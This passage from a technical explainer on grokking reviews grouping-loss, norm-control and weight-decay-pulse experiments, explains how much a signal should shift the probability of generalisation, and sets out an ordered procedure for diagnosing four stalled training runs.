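In total, 22 of 30 runs with the true grouping generalised. The wrong grouping also succeeded because the formula for cos(ω(a − b)) uses the same products of cosines and sines as the formula for cos(ω(a + b)), with one sign changed. Both groupings therefore encourage the regular waves that the network needs for addition.

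### Was the random grouping neutral?

With the true grouping, 22 of 30 networks generalised, compared with 0 of 20 with the random grouping. This difference is too large to be chance, but it does not show that the true grouping helped networks to generalise, because all ten networks without any grouping loss also generalised. The random grouping prevented or greatly delayed generalisation, so it was not a neutral control.

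A network can satisfy the random grouping only by memorising it, and it has to keep doing so throughout training. At full strength, the random grouping loss delayed even the fitting of the training labels to between epoch 10,000 and 15,000. At least 35,000 epochs then remained, longer than the median wait without a grouping loss, so the late start is unlikely to explain every failure. The continuing pressure to keep arbitrary pairs together is a more likely cause. Switching off the random grouping halfway through training would test this. If the networks then generalised after a normal wait, that would show the pressure had been preventing them from generalising.

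Howe interprets the results similarly, arguing that a grouping must be compatible with the features the rule needs. A companion experiment supports this, as only 1 of 15 networks generalised when the groups reflected the size of the numbers, a real but non-periodic pattern. The limitations section still lists this experiment as not yet done, so readers may want to check the companion paper for details.

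Zero successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, because the chance of 20 failures at rate r, (1 − r)²⁰, stays above 5% until r reaches that limit. For 0 of 15, the limit is about 18%. These limits assume independent runs, but Howe reused the same starting weights across conditions, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. They also apply only to generalisation within 50,000 epochs.

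Evidence that the true grouping speeds up learning is mixed. With the grouping loss at full strength, six of ten networks generalised sooner than their counterparts without it, one of them 2.75 times as fast, but two did not generalise within the budget. At the two lower strengths, the typical network took longer to generalise.

The norm-matched runs show that a raised norm does not explain why networks with the true grouping generalised. Ordinary training did not lead to generalisation even when Howe made the norm follow the record from a run that had generalised at epoch 9,800. But this control was not neutral either, because its logits grew to about 10,000, a scale at which softmax collapse could have stopped learning. Repeating the runs with the corrected loss calculation would test whether it did.

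The norm affects timing. When Howe kept the true grouping and held the norm at 45, all ten networks generalised, typically 8.6 times as fast as with neither change. The comparison has no run with the norm held at 45 and no grouping loss, so it does not show how much of the speed-up came from the grouping. Howe cites a law from *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* in which the wait before generalisation is proportional to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which grokking normally occurs. By that law, lowering ρ by 0.1 would roughly halve the wait, even without grouping.

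Howe also tracked two internal signals in all 95 runs, namely how strongly the input weights were concentrated in eight frequencies and how similar the internal states were for test pairs with the same answer. In all 51 runs that generalised, at least one signal crossed a low threshold beforehand. No run reached 80% concentration without generalising. Howe does not report how many of the other 44 runs crossed the low thresholds, but at least one did. This stalled run with the true grouping ended at 54% concentration, above the 45% threshold, with 28% test accuracy. It may have been about to generalise, but it counts as a false alarm because it had not done so within the training budget.

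### Short pulses of weight decay

Another intervention is to change training briefly and see how this affects the rest of the run. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang changed the strength of weight decay for 500 epochs, which they call a pulse, then restored it and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised.

Each pulse started from an exact copy of the network, including the optimiser and random number generator states. The copies differed only in pulse size, so this design avoids most of the matching problems above. Lin and Wang used ten sizes from −0.25 to +0.25, which were small compared with the normal weight decay of 5 on the parity-matching task, 1.5 on sparse parity and 2 on modular addition. They applied pulses at 23,926 starting points in 70 runs, which gave 239,260 branches.

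Early in the plateau, the size of a weight-decay pulse had no consistent relation to its effect on when the network generalised. Later, larger increases in weight decay brought generalisation forward more, and larger decreases delayed it more. In one parity-matching run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance and more than 4,000 epochs before it reached 95%.

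With only five increases and five decreases, some order will arise by chance. A straight line through five randomly ordered effects explains a quarter of their variation on average, so Lin and Wang rescaled their measure as

corrected linearity = (R² − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4),

where R² is the share of variation that the line explains. The result is zero on average for a random order and 1 for a perfect line. Averaged over the 30 parity-matching runs, it approached 1 by the end of the plateau. The weight norm hardly changed for most of that time, so a falling norm does not explain the ordered effects.

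Late pulses also had little effect on which solution the network found. Lin and Wang took the weights of a pulsed branch and of the original run when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured test loss along the straight line between them. After early pulses, the loss often rose in the middle, which indicates two separate solutions. After late pulses, this rise almost vanished, although the pulses still changed the timing.

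These results are good evidence that weight decay controls the pace of the later plateau in networks that will generalise. They do not show whether the ordered effects are specific to such networks, because every run in the analysis eventually generalised. Lin and Wang chose the 30 parity-matching runs for their clear late generalisation, and selected 24 of 508 sparse-parity runs in a similar way. The 16 modular-addition runs were unselected, but all of them generalised. Lin and Wang also treated branches that missed the accuracy threshold as missing data, which removes the longest delays.

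The method measures a change in generalisation time, so it cannot be applied unchanged to failed runs, which never generalise. It also cannot serve as an early warning, because the experimenter has to wait for generalisation to measure the outcome. To map run A's response at step 50,000, the experimenter would have to train the branches until around step 120,000, and by then the original run would have generalised too. A usable version would need an outcome that can be measured in every run, such as the change in test loss 1,000 steps after the pulse. The experimenter could then compare run A with runs B and C.

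### How much a signal should change the odds

Suppose a signal appears in 10 of 10 runs that later generalise and in 6 of 10 controls. If r is the probability of generalisation before looking at the signal, the probability after seeing it is

r × 1 / (r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0.6).

With even odds, r is 0.5 and the result is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. A signal that was present in every successful run raises the probability by only 12.5 percentage points, because it is also common in failed runs.

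The starting probability matters just as much, and it varies widely between experiments. In Lin and Wang's 1,000 parity-matching runs, 17.7% ended with at least 95% test accuracy. In Kataria's experiments on modular addition and division, 83% of the completed runs generalised within the budget.

| Starting probability | After a signal seen in 6 of 10 controls | After a signal seen in 1 of 10 controls |
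|---|---|---|
| 17.7% | 26% | 68% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 91% |
| 83% | 89% | 98% |

Ten controls are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If none of them shows the signal, the true rate could still be about 26%. Seeing the signal would then raise a 50% probability of harmful overfitting to only 79%, even though the signal perfectly separated harmful cases from controls in the experiment.

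The absence of the signal is informative only if the signal is rarely absent from runs that will generalise. Ten detections in ten such runs are compatible with a true detection rate of 74%. If that were the rate and the signal also appeared in 60% of controls, a run with a 50% chance of generalising before the check would still have a 39% chance after the signal was found to be absent.

All these figures are valid only if the controls resemble the run in question and the experimenter looks for the signal at the same training step in each, because controls that trained for longer have had more time to produce it.

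### An ordered procedure for runs A to D

The checks below are ordered from least to most resource-intensive, assuming that the experimenter has the four checkpoints from step 50,000, along with their training data and logs.

1. Look at the record of test accuracy. The earlier peak identifies run D, so the experimenter can restore the checkpoint from step 20,000.
2. Check the split for leaks and the labels for any expected pattern. If order should not matter, (a, b) and (b, a) should have the same label. Run A's training set contains both orders for about 420 sums, and all of them agree. In run B only about four would agree, which identifies it without any knowledge of addition. Run C has about 13 such sums, which is still enough.
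3. Check for softmax collapse and compare the weight decay with values that work on similar tasks. Either problem could keep run A on its plateau.
4. If no pattern is known in advance, train 19 copies on shuffled labels for the same number of steps and compare one measure, chosen beforehand, across all 20 networks. If the original labels are already random, as in run B, the original has only a 1 in 20 chance of the highest value. A higher value than all 19 copies is therefore evidence of structure in the labels, though not of approaching generalisation.
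5. Train a copy with more data, if more is available. Runs A and C should generalise with enough extra pairs, while run B will not.
6. Estimate the waiting time from similar runs and train for about three times as long, saving checkpoints.

After the first five steps, the experimenter can usually identify runs B and D. Runs A and C cannot be identified at step 50,000 unless earlier experiments have shown roughly how many examples the task requires. Step 6 identifies run A, but for run C it shows only that any generalisation would take longer than the budget.

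Two other cases can stay undecided. On an unfamiliar task with no known pattern, random labels can look the same as a rule the network cannot learn, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 in Power and colleagues' experiments. Run D is also harder to recognise without an accuracy log. Many correlation traps would suggest a late collapse, but nobody has yet shown that equally long runs that never generalise lack them.

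If the experimenter must act before they can tell runs A and C apart, collecting more data is safer because it can help both runs, while further training alone helps only run A.
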